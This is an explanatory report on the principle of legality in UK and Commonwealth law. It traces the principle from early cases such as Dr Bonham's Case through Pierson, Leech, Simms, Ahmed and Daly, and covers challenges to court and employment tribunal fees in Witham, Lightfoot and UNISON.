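# The principle of legality in British and Commonwealth law

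## What the principle says and where it came from

The principle of legality is a rule for reading statutes. Courts use it in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and other countries whose law descends from the English common law, the body of law that judges have built up case by case. They presume that general or ambiguous words in a statute do not override fundamental rights or basic legal principles. A legislature can still override them, but only with words that do so expressly or by necessary implication.

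Criminal lawyers also use "the principle of legality" to mean a different rule, that a court may not convict anyone of conduct that was not a crime at the time. This report does not use the phrase in that sense.

### The rule applied to a short statute

An invented Hospitals Act has one working section: "The minister may make rules for the management of hospitals." The minister makes a rule that lets staff open and read every letter leaving a ward, including letters from patients to their lawyers. A patient challenges the rule in court.

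On a literal reading the patient would lose, because handling the post is part of managing a hospital. But the phrase "the management of hospitals" does not mention any interference with a right, though it is wide enough to cover one. Lawyers call such language general words. The common law has long protected confidential communication between lawyer and client (legal professional privilege), because a client who fears disclosure will hold facts back and get worse advice. A court would therefore read the section down, giving it a narrower meaning than its words could bear, so that the minister could make rules for managing hospitals but not for reading what patients write to their lawyers.

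Parliament could get the opposite result expressly by adding the words "including rules for opening letters between patients and their legal advisers". It could also do so by necessary implication, for example if another section required staff to reseal, within a day, any letter to a lawyer that they had opened. That duty would make no sense unless staff were allowed to open such letters, so the power follows from the words. It would not be enough to show that opening letters helps staff find smuggled drugs, or that Parliament would probably have agreed to the power if asked.

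A similar real dispute reached the House of Lords, the UK's highest court until the Supreme Court replaced it in 2009. In *R (Morgan Grenfell & Company Ltd) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2002), a tax inspector with a broad statutory power to demand documents tried to obtain papers that the recipients said were privileged. Lord Hoffmann held that courts will ordinarily take general words not to override fundamental human rights, even where the words could literally do so. One subsection of the tax statute protected privilege, so it could be argued that Parliament had meant to withhold that protection everywhere else. The judges rejected that inference and distinguished a necessary implication from a merely reasonable one. The UK Supreme Court has since treated the case as establishing that inspectors could not use the power to make anyone disclose legal advice.

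### Why a court that cannot strike down an Act can decide what it means

The principle of legality does not give British judges the power that American judges have to set a statute aside. The UK has no codified constitution, and its most basic constitutional rule is parliamentary sovereignty, which means that Parliament can make or repeal any law and no court can strike down its Acts. In *Mechanisms of Constitutional Review*, Reed (2026), the President of the Supreme Court, states the rule as "what the King in Parliament enacts is law". Parliament can repeal even the Human Rights Act 1998 in the ordinary way.

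Much of the law that people meet day to day, however, is delegated legislation, which consists of the rules, orders and regulations that ministers and other bodies make under a power given to them by an Act (a statute passed by Parliament itself). Ministers are not sovereign and have only the power that the Act gives them, so anything they do beyond it is ultra vires ("beyond the powers") and unlawful. The court in the hospital case therefore leaves the Hospitals Act intact and quashes the minister's rule. It first uses the principle of legality to decide how far the power in the Act extends, and then asks whether the rule falls within it.

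Reed gives an early example from taxation, *Attorney General v Wilts United Dairies* (1922). The Food Controller, an official with wide powers over food supply, had charged dairies for licences to buy milk. The House of Lords held that the executive could not levy money for the Crown without Parliament's authority, and that Parliament had not authorised these charges.

A judge's power to read an Act narrowly is not a veto, because if Parliament dislikes the reading it can pass another Act in clearer terms, which the court must then apply. Somebody also has to decide what an Act means before anyone can obey it, and the British constitution gives that task to the courts. Sales (2025), in *Statutory Interpretation in Theory and Practice*, a talk by a Supreme Court judge to the lawyers who draft government bills, adds that statutes enter a legal system already full of rules and expectations,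 which Parliament takes for granted and does not restate each time.

### Two families of older rules

The phrase "principle of legality" first appeared in British cases in 1997, but judges had been reading statutes this way for over four centuries. The Oxford public lawyer Hooper (2024) argues in *Historical Origins of the 'Principle of Legality' in British Public Law* that the rule has no single origin. Hooper sorts its precursors into two loose groups: broad presumptions about how statutes work, and rules that each protect something specific the common law values, such as liberty, property or access to the courts.

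The usual starting point for the broad presumptions is *Stradling v Morgan* (1560). A statute of Edward VI's reign regulated "receivers" and similar officers who collected revenue. Its words were wide enough to cover a receiver working for a private landowner, but the judges confined them to officers of the Crown because the circumstances of the Act showed that Parliament had only those officers in mind. Modern courts take the case to stand for a common-sense rule that judges will imply qualifications into wide and general words to avoid an unreasonable result which Parliament could not have intended. In *Morgan Grenfell*, Lord Hoffmann wrote that the modern principle was "hardly new" and traced it back to this case. *Stradling v Morgan* supplies the technique of reading an unstated limit into general words, but it did not concern fundamental rights, and its test was unreasonableness.

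The same is true of a presumption that Hooper illustrates with *National Assistance Board v Wilkinson* (1952), which concerned a statute making husbands liable to maintain their wives. At common law a husband owed no maintenance to a wife who had deserted him, and the court held that the Act had not removed that exception. Devlin, one of the judges, said that a statute does not fundamentally alter the general law unless it "uses words that point unmistakably to that conclusion". This presumption against casual change protects any settled rule of law, including rules that few people today would defend.

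### From Bonham's imprisonment to a breath test at home

The cases on particular rights look more like the modern principle, and the earliest of the well-known ones is *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610). Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine, practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College fined him, and when he carried on, its officers imprisoned him for seven days. He sued for false imprisonment. The College relied on its royal charter, which an Act of Parliament had confirmed. Coke, who gave judgment as Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, says in his report of the case that one clause of the charter forbade unlicensed practice, on pain of a hundred shillings a month, while another let the College's censors punish bad practice by fine and imprisonment. The court held that the power to imprison applied only to bad practice, so the College could not imprison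 Bonham for practising without a licence.

Coke added a more general reason. The Act allowed the College to hold a prisoner until its own officers chose to release him, so the power had to "be taken strictly" to protect the subject's liberty, according to the early printed text on the website Linguistic DNA. The same text records that judges had earlier read the College's power so narrowly that jailers had no duty to receive the prisoners it sent them. Parliament then passed a further Act, under Queen Mary, which obliged jailers to receive them. Strict reading had led Parliament to state explicitly what it wanted, as defenders of the modern principle say it should.

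*Bonham* is better known for a different passage, in which Coke wrote that the common law will sometimes "control" Acts of Parliament and adjudge them void when they are "against common right and reason". That claim is incompatible with parliamentary sovereignty, and English law did not keep it. Courts continued to read powers to imprison strictly, since doing so leaves the Act in force.

*Entick v Carrington* (1765) is the early case that lawyers cite most readily for the principle, though it fits the principle least well. The King's messengers, carrying a warrant from a Secretary of State, broke into the house of the writer John Entick and took his papers. Entick sued them for trespass and won. The Court of Common Pleas could find no law that authorised the warrant, and held that long official practice was no substitute for one. There was no statute whose general words the judges could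 read narrowly. *Entick* instead supplied the starting position that an official who enters a home or seizes goods needs legal authority, and has none unless the law provides it. In the later cases, courts decide how much authority a vague statute gives.

The statute in *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863) required a builder to notify the local board before starting a house, and allowed the board to demolish the house if he did not. The board said Cooper had given no notice, and it demolished his half-built house without hearing from him. The Act did not require a hearing and seemed to settle the matter, but the Court of Common Pleas held the board liable because the common law would supply the safeguard that the legislature had left out. The judges attached a condition to a power, whereas in *Bonham* they had declined to extend one. The distinction still matters because a court departs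 further from Parliament's text when it adds a condition than when it chooses the narrower of two meanings.

In *Re Boaler* (1915), the Court of Appeal interpreted an 1896 statute that let the courts stop people who habitually brought hopeless cases from starting "legal proceedings" without permission. Boaler, who was under such an order, wanted to bring a private prosecution. The phrase could cover criminal proceedings or only civil ones, and the court chose the narrower meaning. Scrutton accepted that Parliament could deprive a subject of access to the King's courts, wholly or in part, but insisted that judges should watch the language of any such statute jealously and extend it no further than clear words required. That is very nearly the modern principle, without the name. Hooper finds a still older version in *R v Morley* (1760), where Lord Mansfield held that only express words, not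 general ones, could remove the court's supervision of local justices. The same reasoning leads to *Anisminic* in 1968.

By the twentieth century there were many such decisions. Varuhas (2020), in *The Principle of Legality*, lists cases protecting liberty, land, the enjoyment of land, and goods, ending with *Morris v Beardmore* (1981). After a road accident, police officers went to Morris's house, stayed after he had told them to leave, and asked him for a breath test. He refused and was prosecuted. The Road Traffic Act 1972 let constables require a test from a driver after an accident but did not say where. As Hooper explains, the House of Lords held that the Act did not authorise a constable to trespass to make the demand, because Parliament had not expressly permitted the tort. Lord Scarman called the privacy of the home a "fundamental" right and remarked that the adjective would sound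 unfamiliar to common lawyers, though its use became routine within twenty years.

### The name, and how much came with it

The name came from *Halsbury's Laws of England*, the standard encyclopaedia of English law, and Lord Steyn brought it into the law reports in *Regina v Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex Parte Pierson* (1997). Pierson was serving a life sentence for murder. One Home Secretary had fixed his tariff, the minimum term that a life prisoner serves for punishment and deterrence, and a later one proposed in effect to lengthen it. The statute gave the Home Secretary wide discretion over the release of life prisoners and did not bar him from increasing a tariff. The House of Lords held that he had no power to do so once he had fixed the tariff and told the prisoner.

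Lord Browne-Wilkinson said, in words later courts have often repeated, that a power in general terms does not authorise acts that damage the citizen's legal rights or the basic principles underlying the country's law unless Parliament has made that intention clear. Lord Steyn started from a common law principle that nobody may retrospectively increase a lawful sentence passed by a judge. Although the Home Secretary is not a judge, Lord Steyn reasoned that fixing a tariff is a decision about punishment, so the same protection should apply. He also reasoned that Parliament must be presumed not to legislate against the rule of law without the clearest provision.

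Lord Hoffmann, whose statement of the rule in *Simms* two years later became the standard one, thought the principle was largely old law under a new name. The constitutional scholar Aileen Kavanagh agrees, and Sales quotes her as calling it "a new label for a centuries-old canon of construction". The High Court of Australia had been applying a similar presumption, without that label, since *Potter v Minahan* in 1908.

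Sales is less sure, and the doubt has some force. The old presumption protected rights whose content the ordinary law had already fixed. *Pierson* applied the same method to something more abstract, closer to a principle than to a right and without clear limits. Lord Steyn drew on a textbook, *Cross on Statutory Interpretation*, and moved from its "well-recognised rules" to its "long-standing principles of constitutional and administrative law". Sales thinks this step lets judges do much more to a statute, because they now help decide both how clearly Parliament must speak and what it must speak clearly about.

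The older cases mostly support this. Bonham sued for false imprisonment, and Entick and Cooper sued for trespass. Each had plainly suffered a legal wrong unless some law excused it, so the court only had to decide whether the excuse was good. *Morris* also concerned trespass. Pierson had no such claim because he was lawfully in prison, and the House of Lords had to work out the principle that protected him before it could say that general words did not override it. *Re Boaler* fits this contrast less well, since access to the courts is not a right against trespassers or jailers, yet Scrutton protected it in 1915 with the full modern reasoning.

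Older cases can also be misread as applications of the modern principle. Sales observes that since the 1990s the principle has absorbed once separate doctrines, including the duty to use statutory powers fairly. *Cooper* belongs to that doctrine, and its judges were not applying a general theory of fundamental rights. Courts have long required clear words to protect liberty, property and access to the courts, but they have only recently grouped these protections under a single heading and become ready to add further rights and principles. Hooper, who stresses the continuity, also finds no agreed method for deciding which values take priority.

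## Prisoners' letters and interviews in Leech and Simms

Several of the cases behind the modern principle, including *Pierson*, concerned prisoners. Prison officials control most of a prisoner's day and draw much of their authority from one short provision, section 47(1) of the Prison Act 1952. It lets the Home Secretary make rules for "the regulation and management of prisons", including rules on how prisoners are classified, treated, employed and disciplined. These general words do not mention letters, lawyers, journalists or courts.

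The Home Secretary used section 47(1) to make the Prison Rules 1964, which are delegated legislation. The Prison Service then issued standing orders telling governors how to run visits and correspondence, and the Home Office had policies on how governors should apply those orders. A governor who stops a letter must be able to trace the authority for doing so back to section 47(1).

In *Raymond v Honey* (1982), the House of Lords held that a prison governor committed contempt of court by stopping a prisoner's letter asking the High Court to punish the governor himself for contempt. Lord Wilberforce started from the rule that a convicted prisoner keeps every civil right that the law has not removed expressly or by necessary implication. Access to a court was such a right, and nothing in section 47 of the Prison Act 1952 authorised interference with it. He read the Prison Rules just as narrowly,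 because otherwise they would have been ultra vires.

An obstacle to reaching the courts could be unlawful even if it fell short of a ban. Reviewing these cases in the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex Parte Daly* (2001), Lord Bingham cites *Ex parte Anderson* (1984), which concerned a standing order restricting lawyers' visits. Under the order, a prisoner who wanted advice about suing over his treatment also had to complain to the prison authorities. The court accepted that this might be good administration, but held the order ultra vires because it impeded access to the courts.

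### The letters in Leech

Mark Leech, a prisoner, challenged rule 33(3) of the Prison Rules, which let a governor read every letter to or from a prisoner and stop any that was "objectionable" or "of inordinate length". A separate rule protected letters between prisoners and their lawyers, but only about cases that had already begun. It did not protect a prisoner who was still deciding whether to sue, which is when most people need a lawyer's advice.

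Lord Steyn, then a judge of the Court of Appeal, gave the court's judgment in May 1993. He found the rule clear and unambiguous, according to Magrath's summary in *The Independent* the day after the judgment (*Law Report*, 1993). Because "every letter" includes a letter to a solicitor, the court could not save the rule by reading it narrowly, and had to decide whether section 47(1) authorised a rule that wide.

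The section plainly did not do so expressly. Lord Steyn accepted that it conferred some power over letters by necessary implication, since nobody can run a prison without any control over what goes in and out. A prisoner could otherwise label an escape plan as legal correspondence. But the implied power extended only as far as the need for it. The Home Secretary could not show "a self-evident and pressing need" for an unrestricted power to read these letters and to stop them for being too long or objectionable. Section 47(1) allowed staff to screen legal letters only as far as necessary to check that they were genuine. Rule 33(3) went much further, so it was invalid as far as it applied to legal letters.

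Under *Leech*, therefore, the government must show a pressing need for the interference, and the interference must be the smallest that will meet that need. An official who fails either requirement has gone beyond the power in the Act.

Ministers responded with a narrower rule, which also took account of a 1992 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about a Scottish prisoner's letters. *Daly* records that a governor may now open a legal letter only with reasonable cause to believe that it contains an illicit enclosure, or that its contents are criminal or endanger security or somebody's safety. The governor may read it only on the second ground. The prisoner must have the chance to be present when staff open it.

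### Two life prisoners and their journalists

A jury convicted Ian Simms of murder in 1989, although nobody had found the victim's body. Michael O'Brien was convicted of murder and robbery in 1988. Both men received life sentences, failed to get permission to appeal and maintained their innocence. Their cases could return to the Court of Appeal only if they were referred by the Home Secretary or, later, by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. In practice a reference usually required new evidence.

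Bob Woffinden, a journalist who specialised in wrongful convictions, had written to and visited Simms since 1990. Karen Voisey of BBC Wales interviewed O'Brien eight times in 1995. Woffinden's visits ended after the dead woman's mother objected to the press coverage and her MP took the matter to the Home Office. Governors told both journalists that they could return only if they signed an undertaking not to publish anything from their visits. Both refused, and the prisoners applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful. The House of Lords decided the case, *Reg. v. Home Secretary, Ex p. Simms* (2000), in July 1999.

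The governors had relied on two paragraphs of a standing order. Under paragraph 37, professional visits by journalists "should in general not be allowed", and a journalist who came as a friend or relative had to promise in writing not to use material from the visit professionally. Paragraph 37A applied when a governor made an exception and admitted a journalist in a professional capacity. The governor had to approve each interview, and could set conditions for it and control how the journalist used the material. The Home Secretary's lawyers argued that these paragraphs authorised what they called a "blanket ban", with rare exceptions such as for a prisoner who could not read or write.

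The prisoners won before the first judge, Latham. The Prison Service's main evidence was that interviews might expose victims' families and the public to distressing details of crimes. Latham accepted that prisons must control journalists' visits, but he held that this evidence did not justify forbidding all use of what a journalist learned on a visit, because the ban was more than the minimum interference necessary.

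In December 1997 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The Prison Service had added evidence that journalists might distort what prisoners told them and that disappointed prisoners might cause trouble for staff. Lord Justice Kennedy thought that a prisoner had no right to speak to the media through a journalist, and that losing any such right was "part and parcel" of a prison sentence. Lord Justice Judge began from the presumption that prisoners keep their civil rights, but thought the interference slight because a prisoner could still write to a journalist.

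The prisoners answered that last point with new evidence in the House of Lords. Woffinden gave details of some 60 cases over ten years in which journalists had substantially helped expose miscarriages of justice and the courts had later quashed the convictions. Woffinden was not neutral, and the list does not show that a prison interview was decisive in each case. Lord Steyn took it only as showing "in a general way" that investigative journalism was valuable.

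Lord Steyn gave more weight to a sworn statement by the solicitor Gareth Peirce, who had acted in more than 20 references that ended with quashed convictions. Peirce explained that legal aid did not pay for new investigations, that more than nine in ten applicants to the Commission had no solicitor, and that new cases faced a wait of at least two years. Newspapers and broadcasters had the money to look for evidence, but no journalist would spend it without first meeting the prisoner. The Home Secretary's lawyers had permission to challenge this statement but did not. Lord Steyn also noted that interviews had taken place until about 1995 and that nobody had shown that they harmed discipline.

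### The paragraphs survived and the policy did not

The House of Lords declared that the Home Secretary's blanket policy and the governors' decisions under it were unlawful, but it did not strike down paragraphs 37 and 37A. The prisoners' lawyers had argued that these paragraphs were ultra vires. The judges instead read them down, so that they did not authorise a total ban, and left them in force.

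Lord Steyn first assumed that the paragraphs meant what the Home Secretary claimed. He concluded that they would then be ultra vires, because they would destroy a right and section 47(1) did not allow that. He then considered whether they had that meaning. He thought there was "force" in the Home Secretary's interpretation if the paragraphs were read literally. But the prisoners were relying on a fundamental right, to seek a journalist's help in an effort to reopen their cases, so the principle of legality applied "even in the absence of an ambiguity". Under that principle, the paragraphs left the right untouched and were therefore valid.

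Lord Steyn's version of the principle of legality applies even when a text is unambiguous. It therefore goes further than the common judicial practice of resolving doubts about a statute by choosing the more reasonable of two meanings. Under his version, the legal meaning of clear words can differ from their ordinary meaning. This gives rights more protection, but it also means that a governor or prisoner cannot learn the law from paragraph 37 alone. The invalid rule in *Leech* had to be replaced, whereas the standing order in *Simms* could keep its old wording, with a limit that appeared only in the law reports.

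Two of the five judges, Lord Hobhouse and Lord Millett, thought the wording of the Home Office's instructions allowed some interviews. Paragraph 37 excluded journalists only "in general", and paragraph 37A provided for exceptional visits, so in their view the Home Office had been misapplying its own instructions. Lord Hobhouse would have let the governors' decisions stand, because neither journalist had asked for a professional visit under paragraph 37A or explained why another interview was needed. Lord Millett replied that asking would have made no difference, since the policy was to refuse everyone. If they were right about the wording, the prisoners could have won without a strong presumption about rights. Later courts have adopted the reasoning of Lord Steyn, with whom Lord Browne-Wilkinson and Lord Hoffmann agreed.

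The right the prisoners won was also narrow. Lord Steyn thought that a prisoner could not demand interviews to join a debate about politics or the economy. The claim succeeded because free speech here served access to justice. Even then, governors could require prisoners to try correspondence first and could regulate the interview.

### Lord Hoffmann's argument from political cost

Lord Hoffmann added a short speech on why courts should read legislation this way in a country whose Parliament is sovereign. His argument can be set out in four steps:

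1. Parliament can legislate against fundamental rights, and the only restraints on it are political.
2. Those restraints work only if people notice what a law will do. When a law uses general words, there is "too great a risk" that nobody in the democratic process will see how far it reaches.
3. Clear words bring the effect into view, so that Parliament "must squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost".
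4. Courts should therefore presume that even the most general words leave basic rights intact, unless express words or necessary implication show otherwise.

The claim about unnoticed effects is plausible for section 47(1). A member of Parliament reading a power to manage prisons would have had no particular reason to consider whether a life prisoner could talk to a reporter. If the section had included a power to stop prisoners from seeking help to overturn their convictions, somebody would probably have asked why.

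The argument applies less neatly to the standing order in *Simms*, because officials wrote paragraphs 37 and 37A and Parliament never voted on them. Lord Hoffmann described the case as deciding that the principle covers subordinate legislation as well as Acts. But if the Home Secretary had redrafted paragraph 37 to ban every interview expressly, the new paragraph would still have been ultra vires, for the reason Lord Steyn gave. The clear words have to be in an Act, because only Parliament can take the right away.

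The argument is also in some tension with the exception for necessary implication, because legislators who might overlook what a bill leaves unstated might also overlook what it implies. The best answer is that a necessary implication follows so closely from the express words that an attentive reader would see it, but this is true only while courts keep the exception as strict as it was in *Morgan Grenfell*.

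Lord Hoffmann went on to say that British courts therefore apply principles "little different" from those of countries whose constitutions limit the legislature. *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law* (Singh, 2026), a lecture by a Court of Appeal judge, calls that debatable. A legislature under a written constitution usually cannot cure an unconstitutional law by restating it in clearer language, but the UK Parliament can, and in 2010 it did so in less than a week.

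### How Parliament answered Ahmed

*Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010) concerned the United Nations Act 1946, which lets ministers make orders containing whatever provision appears "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain decisions of the UN Security Council. Ministers had used it to freeze the assets of people they linked to terrorism. One order let the Treasury act on reasonable suspicion alone, and the suspect then needed a licence to use his own money. Another applied to people on a UN list of associates of al-Qaida and the Taliban, who had no effective way to challenge their listing in court. Ministers had to lay the orders before Parliament, but neither House had to approve them.

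In January 2010 the Supreme Court relied on *Simms* to hold that such general words did not authorise interference on this scale. The Security Council had called for action against people who commit or support terrorist acts, and the Treasury itself had added the reasonable suspicion test. The court quashed the suspicion-based order and the disputed part of the other. On 4 February it refused the government's request to suspend the effect of its ruling. Parliament then passed the Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010, which received royal assent on 10 February and treated the suspicion-based orders as valid until the end of the year.

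A sceptic could point out that when the court insisted on clear words, Parliament supplied them so quickly that members had little time to confront what they were doing. Members were unlikely to lose votes by freezing terrorism suspects' bank accounts, and convicted murderers also have few supporters in Parliament. The safeguard Lord Hoffmann described depends on political consequences, which may be weakest when the people affected most need protection. Even when Parliament has more time, express wording does not guarantee attention, because members can pass a long bill without reading every clause.

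Defenders can fairly reply that ministers had frozen these assets without any vote before the judgment, whereas afterwards they had to ask for the power openly and members could object on the record. The emergency Act also had an expiry date, and Parliament replaced it with a permanent one in December 2010. The new Act required reasonable belief, a higher standard than suspicion, for any freeze lasting more than 30 days, and gave those affected a right of appeal to a court. It is hard to know how much of that improvement came from parliamentary debate, because the government had changed in May and ministers were also worried about further human rights litigation.

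One episode cannot show whether clear words generally produce debate. *Leech* suggests that governments often don't ask Parliament for clear words after losing in court, since ministers there wrote a narrower rule under the same section of the Act. Lord Hoffmann's argument is more convincing as an account of who should take responsibility for overriding a right than as a prediction that Parliament will think hard before doing it. *Ahmed* is a success in terms of responsibility, because elected members had to vote for a power that ministers had previously assumed.

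### Daly and the move towards proportionality

The next important prison case arose from an escape in September 1994, when six prisoners classed as exceptional risks got out of a special security unit at Whitemoor prison. They had collected equipment that searches should have found. An inquiry recommended searching cells frequently and without the prisoner present, so that he could not intimidate staff. In 1995 the Home Secretary adopted this policy for all closed prisons in England and Wales. During a search, officers had to examine the prisoner's legal correspondence in his absence, but only to check that it was genuine and that nothing was hidden in it.

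*Daly* records that the inquiry never considered legal professional privilege. Lord Hoffmann had worried that a legislature might not notice some effects, and here a careful official inquiry had missed one. Daly, a long-term prisoner, accepted that officers could search his cell without him and examine his legal papers. He asked only that he ordinarily be present while they examined the papers.

Lord Bingham first held that the policy infringed the right to confidentiality, because some officers would read more than they should, and prisoners who feared this would write less freely to their lawyers. He accepted that staff needed to make some check on legal papers, but asked whether they needed to exclude every prisoner, however well behaved, from every search. The prison service argued that prisoners who were present might intimidate officers, wear down their vigilance or learn their methods.

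Lord Bingham thought that staff could deal with these risks by excluding prisoners who caused trouble or seemed likely to. He cited Full Sutton prison, where staff had sealed legal papers in a numbered bag during the search and examined them when the prisoner returned, apparently without difficulty. He also cited Scotland, where officers searched cells with the prisoner present, although Scottish prisons held few high-risk inmates. In all the recent searches, staff had identified only two illicit items among legal documents. The House of Lords therefore held that section 47(1) did not authorise so much intrusion, and declared the policy void to the extent that it always required the prisoner's absence.

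Lord Bingham also stated the protection more strongly than *Simms* had. He said that access to a court, access to legal advice and confidential communication with a lawyer could be curtailed "only by clear and express words", and then only as far as was reasonably necessary. He did not mention necessary implication in that sentence, though he recorded without criticism that *Leech* had found an implied power to screen letters. The necessity requirement makes sense as a limit on ministers using a power under an Act, but it cannot bind Parliament, which may override a right by more than is necessary if its words are clear enough.

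*Leech* and *Daly* raise the question of what a court reads into a statute when it applies the principle. The court could read in a flat exclusion, so that a general power never permits interference with the protected right, or a justification test, so that the power permits interference only as far as the government can show a need for it. Lord Sales prefers flat exclusions, according to the public lawyer Mark Elliott, who responds to one of his lectures in *Taking the constitution seriously*, a post on the blog Public Law for Everyone. Lord Sales argues that a court which adds a requirement of justification to a clear statutory power comes close to inventing a constraint because it likes the idea. Elliott replies that section 47(1) confers a loosely worded discretion with no precise limits to preserve, and that both prison cases limited it by asking what was necessary. Their disagreement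 is part of a wider dispute over whether the principle always applies with the same strength.

Elliott has the better account of these two cases. The court in *Leech* stated flatly that section 47(1) authorises no rule that impedes communication with a solicitor about possible proceedings, but it also allowed some screening, and only a justification test can accommodate both. Lord Sales's concern about judicial discretion is still fair. The Court of Appeal had twice examined the search policy and concluded that it was the minimum intrusion consistent with security. The House of Lords asked much the same question and disagreed. Judges applying a necessity test must decide how much risk a prison should accept, a subject prison staff know more about.

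Lord Steyn used *Daly* to explain how the law was changing. Under the traditional standard, named after the *Wednesbury* case of 1948, a court could overturn the substance of an official decision only if no reasonable authority could have made it. By the 1990s the courts had added heightened scrutiny for cases about fundamental rights, requiring a stronger justification for a more serious interference. In 1995 the Court of Appeal applied this scrutiny to the ban on gay people serving in the armed forces and still upheld it, though reluctantly. The European Court of Human Rights later found a violation, and held that the British threshold for intervention was so high that the judges had never really considered whether the ban was necessary.

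The Human Rights Act 1998, which came fully into force in 2000, required British courts to decide for themselves whether officials had breached rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. For those cases Lord Steyn adopted the test of proportionality, under which a court decides whether an interference serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim and strikes a fair balance. He expected most cases to come out the same way under either approach, but noted that a court applying proportionality may have to examine the balance an official has struck and the weight given to each interest. He denied that this allowed judges to retake the decision.

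Lord Bingham decided *Daly* under the common law alone, then found that the Convention led to the same result. The common law has since moved some way towards proportionality on its own. Singh points out that courts now apply proportionality when a public body goes back on a promise or departs from its own policy, even where no Convention right is involved. In other cases they still ask whether a decision was reasonable, but Singh thinks this standard has become flexible enough to be as powerful as proportionality in some contexts.

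## Court and tribunal fees in Witham and UNISON

The prisoners in *Leech* and *Simms* challenged rules about letters and visits. People outside prison more often face a simpler obstacle, the fee for starting a case. In *Witham* (1997) and *UNISON* (2017), the courts had to decide whether the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, could use a general power to charge fees in a way that left some people unable to sue. The Lord Chancellor lost both cases, although neither of the Acts that gave the power set an upper limit on the fees.

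### A £500 fee on £58 a week

John Witham was a former businessman living on income support, a state benefit that paid him £58 a week. He wanted to sue an insurance company for libel, but legal aid did not cover defamation, so he planned to represent himself. Until January 1997, people on income support who had no lawyer paid no court fees, and the Lord Chancellor could reduce or waive fees for others in exceptional hardship.

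*The Supreme Court Fees (Amendment) Order 1996* ended both concessions. It also raised the fee for starting a claim to £120 for claims under £10,000 and £500 for claims without a limit, according to the law report in The Independent's *New court fees denied access to justice* (1997). The larger fee was more than eight weeks of Witham's income. The Lord Chancellor had made the order under section 130 of the Supreme Court Act 1981, which let him set fees for the higher courts of England and Wales, then known together as the Supreme Court. The Treasury and four of the most senior judges had agreed to it. The Independent's *Judges declare court fee hike a bar to justice* explained that the increases followed from a government policy of making the courts pay for themselves.

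The fees also affected people in cases other than libel. Lord Reed summarised the other evidence in *Witham* twenty years later, in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). One person on income support was facing eviction and could not afford the £20 fee to join the proceedings.

Mr Justice Laws noted that judges had often called access to the courts a constitutional right but had never explained what this could mean where Parliament is supreme. He defined a constitutional right as one that the state can remove only by a specific provision in an Act, or by regulations made under an Act that specifically confers a power to remove it. The case summary *Regina v Lord Chancellor ex parte John Witham* reproduces the passage, in which he added that "General words will not suffice".

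Nothing in section 130 would have alerted a reader that the Lord Chancellor might price people out of court altogether. The order did that to people like Witham, so to that extent it was ultra vires. Two years later, in *Simms*, Lord Hoffmann raised much the same concern about effects that nobody in Parliament notices.

Laws was stricter than most later judges in saying that Parliament would have to authorise the exclusion "in effect by express provision", which leaves almost no room for necessary implication. Lord Browne-Wilkinson approved *Witham* a few months later in *Pierson*, but declined to endorse that part of the decision.

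Ten days after the judgment, a minister told the House of Commons that the Lord Chancellor had restored the old exemptions, in the county courts and family cases as well (Hansard, 1997). The government changed the delegated legislation rather than asking Parliament for a clearer power, as it had done with the prison rules after *Leech*.

### Why a bankruptcy deposit survived

The following year Laws upheld a charge that prevented Mrs Lightfoot from petitioning for her own bankruptcy because she had no means of paying it. She owed nearly £60,000 and had no significant assets. Bankruptcy stops creditors from pursuing a debtor and usually cancels the debts after three years. Every petitioner first had to deposit £250, which nobody had power to waive, towards the fees of the official receiver, the public official who investigates a bankrupt's affairs and administers the assets.

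Mrs Lightfoot's lawyers argued that her case was like *Witham*. Laws disagreed because *Witham* protected people who needed a judge to settle a dispute, and nobody disputed what she owed. She wanted to benefit from a scheme for debtors that Parliament had chosen to create and could charge for, and that a government department could have run instead of the courts.

The Court of Appeal's *Lightfoot v The Lord Chancellor* (1999), decided in the same month as *Simms*, went the same way. Lord Justice Simon Brown put more weight on the fact that the deposit paid for the official receiver, whereas the fee in *Witham* paid for the court. Since *Witham*, poor debtors had been able to get the court fee on a bankruptcy petition waived, and only the deposit stood in their way. He conceded that each distinction might look weak alone, but thought that the two together took the case outside the *Witham*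 principle. It is not obvious that two weak distinctions together justify a different result, and the deposit kept Mrs Lightfoot out as completely as the fee had kept Witham out.

In the alternative, he said that even if she had a constitutional right, Parliament had authorised its removal. Bankruptcy rules had required a deposit from every petitioner since 1883. The Insolvency Act 1986 expressly let the Lord Chancellor require deposits as security for fees, and the rules requiring them came into force on the same day as the Act. Philip Sales, now Lord Sales, argued for the government that Parliament must have known it was continuing the deposit requirement. Simon Brown found this argument "irresistible".

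Laws had rejected the same argument, reasoning that an Act is not clear enough to remove a constitutional right if a judge needs the history of the rules to make its meaning clear. Simon Brown replied that this follows only if express words are required. Later law supports him on this point, since *Simms* allows for necessary implication. But an implication that depends on a century of earlier rules is much harder for a reader of the Act to see than one that follows from its wording.

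### What employees had to pay from 2013

Employment tribunals decide disputes about matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination at work, and most of these claims can go nowhere else. Until July 2013 the tribunals were free. The Lord Chancellor then introduced fees under section 42 of the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007, which let him "prescribe fees" for them by order. A person claiming alone had to pay in two stages:

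| Type of case | To start | For a hearing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (simpler claims, such as unpaid wages) | £160 | £230 | £390 |
| Type B (such as unfair dismissal and discrimination) | £250 | £950 | £1,200 |
| Appeal | £400 | £1,200 | £1,600 |

The government's lawyers could not explain how officials had arrived at any of these figures. The fees also did not depend on the amount claimed. In the county court, which hears ordinary small claims, a person suing online for £300 paid £50.

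Ministers said that a remission scheme, which reduced or cancelled the fee for people with little money, would keep the tribunals open to everyone, but its limits on income and savings were tight. A couple who each earned the minimum wage would not normally get any reduction on a type A claim. A claimant with £3,000 in savings got no help with either fee, however low her income, so a woman selected for redundancy on discriminatory grounds could lose her remission because of her redundancy payment. The Lord Chancellor could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but did so only 31 times in a year when people brought 86,130 individual claims. Officials had forecast that 77% of claimants would get full or partial remission, but by 2016 about 29% did.

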